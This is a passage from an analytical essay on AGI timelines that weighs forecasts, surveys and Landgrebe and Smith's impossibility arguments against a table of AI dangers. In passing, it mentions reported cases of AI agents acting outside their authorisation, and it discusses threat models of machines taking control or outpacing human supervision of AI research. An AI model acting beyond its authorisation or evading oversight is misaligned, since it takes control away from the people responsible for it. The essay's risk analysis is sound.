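Rejecting the metaphysical arguments would raise the forecast by less, because the missing 20% covers many other doubts. AGI might arrive after 2100 or cost too much, or the panel might fail to agree that it had arrived. A company might also build AGI and not sell it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Suppose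 metaphysical doubts account for 5 of the 20 percentage points. Without them, the chance of arrival before 2100 rises from 80% to $80/95$, or about 84%, and the forecast for 2050 from 40% to about 42%.

Multiplying medians only approximates the panel's median forecast for 2050. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 90%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall forecasts for 2050 are 18%, 64% and 20%, with a median of 20%. The institute would need each panelist's pair of answers to calculate that median exactly.

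### Why people who accept possibility still disagree

Of 103 AI researchers who answered a survey in October 2026, four said AGI can't be achieved and 23 said it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article. The survey defined AGI more loosely than Davidson does, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

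Even the forecasters who expect AGI give dates that are decades apart. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its latest estimates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, Inc. Russia reported a new estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Hassabis's most recent estimate appears in the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, covers a survey of 1,580 researchers by the group AI Impacts. The group published the survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024.

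| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
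| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, but their dates are 56 years apart. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such wording effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. By comparison, a credence of about 10% in an impossibility argument delayed the median date in the earlier example by only three years.

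Researchers disagree more substantially about what happens when AI starts to do AI research. Those whom Field and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that AI agents will get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, until they work as autonomous developers. Some expect each generation of AI to then build the next one faster. Others expect progress to slow because experiments take time and computing power, however clever the researcher is.

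The AI Futures Project most recently changed its forecasts because of evidence that AI was speeding up AI progress. In August, the group wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project had thought such a large effect was very unlikely this early. All its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI.

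These forecasts depend heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They also assume that what holds for research will extend to all other office work. But the panel's experts answered six months before METR's estimate, so part of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project may be due to their having older evidence.

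Recent forecasting records also favour earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This is a fair reason to make the panel's dates earlier, but a good record over 18 months is weak evidence about how long the hardest remaining tasks will take. The experts also had no single view to correct. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

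### Limits on one method

People who accept that AGI is possible also disagree about whether current methods can produce it. In the October survey of 103 researchers, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough, and 26.2% said that they might be. Hassabis has listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems, but still expects AGI within two or three years.

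Yann LeCun's claim that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence belongs in this dispute. It concerns one method, and he wants researchers to pursue others. A forecaster who finds him convincing should lower her probability of AGI in the next few years, when language models are the leading candidate. She has much less reason to lower it for 2100, because engineers would have decades to try something else. She would repeat Dreyfus's mistake if she treated LeCun's claim as an argument that AGI will never be built.

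### Possible, likely, soon and inevitable

Even if AGI is possible, how likely it is depends on everything that could stop people from building it, and calling it inevitable means claiming that nothing could. A crewed landing on Mars, for example, breaks no law of nature, but someone who inferred from this in 1970 that it would happen soon would have been wrong, and it may never happen if nobody wants to pay for it.

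Cost could stop it, since both Davidson's definition and the panel's set a maximum price. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report by an international panel every five years, gives some reason to take this seriously. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) lists among the 2026 report's main findings that developers who improve AI by using ever more data and computing power are running into limits on both and are turning to other methods. But prices could fall again, as they have for most computing.

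People could also choose not to build AGI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Governments could turn that preference into law, though the AI100 panel found little international consensus on how to govern AI. A catastrophe could also happen before anyone builds AGI.

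Choice and law are more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it forever, because people have to keep renewing the decision not to build it. Suppose AGI becomes feasible and, despite a ban, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds it. The chance that nobody has built it after fifty years is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. A ban that grew stricter over time could make that chance much higher. But a forecaster who expects a ban should usually move probability to later dates as well as to "never".

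Lifland and colleagues want an immediate industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, and then an international agreement. They forecast what will happen without a deliberate slowdown, hoping to bring one about. If governments acted on the warning and no superhuman researcher appeared in 2027, this wouldn't show that the forecast had been wrong, let alone that such a machine was impossible.

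### "Artificial Intelligence without Fear"

Landgrebe and Smith think that if an impossibility argument is right, the main reason to fear AI disappears. The subtitle of their book is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, and their 2026 paper describes the idea that people are building the tools of their own destruction as extreme hyperbole. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022) gives their reasons. They say there cannot be systems that are more powerful than humans, that are evil, or that can "will" a takeover. They also say that every AI application depends on human intentions, even if the intention is to produce random outputs.

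How much comfort this offers depends on what each danger requires.

| Danger | Does it need AGI (capability definition)? | Does it need a conscious machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to break into computers | No | No |
| Faked video makes real evidence hard to trust | No | No |
| A few companies or states control the leading systems | No | No |
| Military AI attacks the wrong people | No | No |
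| AI takes over AI research faster than people can supervise it | Not all of it | No |
| Machines replace people in virtually all office work | Yes | No |
| Machines take control despite human resistance | Perhaps not all of it | No |
| Machines suffer | No | Yes |

None of the first four dangers requires anything that Landgrebe and Smith call impossible. The AI100 report treats cyber abuse as a major area of risk, says that military AI is already transforming active conflicts, and warns that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are trustworthy. It also finds that a small number of American and Chinese organisations control the most advanced development. Landgrebe and Smith's theory sets hardly any limit on how dangerous cyber abuse could become. Software follows explicit rules, so it is much closer to what they call a logic system than to a complex one, and they accept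 that machines can outperform people in settings with fixed rules. Nothing in their book therefore rules out a program that is far better than any human at finding flaws in other programs.

Consciousness is relevant only to the last row of the table. If Seth or Lerchner is right, people needn't worry that they are hurting their computers, at least with anything like present hardware. Suffering doesn't require AGI, since mice can presumably suffer without human-level intelligence. The arguments about consciousness don't affect the other dangers in the table, so Briggs's inference from "no mind" to "no danger" fails.

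Landgrebe and Smith's denial that machines can have a will has the same weakness. A barbecue fire has no will and starts with a human intention to cook, but it can still spread to a forest. In 2026 OpenAI and other developers disclosed cases in which AI agents had acted outside their authorisation, according to a Greek article on Insider.gr based on Bloomberg's reporting. The systems' behaviour depended on human intentions, because people had set their tasks, but it doesn't follow that people intended what the systems did or could stop it in time.

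### Dangers that seem to need AGI

Landgrebe and Smith have a better case about machines taking control. If no machine can match people's ability to cope with new situations, people will always have some advantage over machines, which they might use to win. A machine that tried to run the world would eventually meet an emergency it couldn't handle. If their theory is right, this is a sensible reason to expect a lower risk.

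Even if machines can never match every human ability, they could still be dangerous. People have driven many species to extinction that could outrun them or had a better sense of smell, and a virus can kill millions without any intelligence. To show that machines can't take control, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that machines must fail at something that taking control requires, such as breaking into computers, deceiving people or controlling weapons. Their argument therefore needs the bridging premise again, this time to link what machines can't do to causing harm rather than to doing work.

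AI could also automate AI research without being AGI, since it could do this work and still be bad at diplomacy or teaching history. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that good research needs the open-ended judgement that machines lack. If so, their theory predicts that AI laboratories will still need people, and this can soon be tested by whether the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 comes true.

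Someone who isn't certain about the argument can work out how much it should reassure her. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Portfolio notes that such figures are judgements about something unprecedented, and their accuracy is uncertain. Take 10% as a starting point, and suppose that 9 of the 10 percentage points come from scenarios that need AGI and one from scenarios that don't. With a credence $c$ that AGI is impossible, the risk becomes

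$$(1 - c) \times 9\% + 1\%$$

| Credence that AGI is impossible | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 1% |

The split between 9 and 1 is invented, and someone who thinks nearly all the danger depends on AGI would put the last figure lower. But even a person who is 90% sure of Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion would be left with a risk of nearly 2%, which is far higher than the risk people accept when they fly.

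### Dangers that grow if the argument is right

If Landgrebe and Smith are right that machines can't be relied on when circumstances change, some dangers are greater than most people think. War is full of such changes because each side tries to surprise the other. A general who accepted their argument should be very afraid of a weapon that chooses its own targets, and a hospital or electricity company that accepted it should be wary of letting AI make decisions without supervision. An optimist about AGI might expect later versions to cope with such changes.

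Landgrebe and Smith also think that much of the money companies are investing to reach general intelligence may be "money down the drain". According to the AI100 report, investment in AI infrastructure is already supporting parts of the American economy and raising fears of a financial bubble. If nobody can build a machine with general intelligence, investors will lose a great deal of money when they find out, and so may people who never invested in AI companies.
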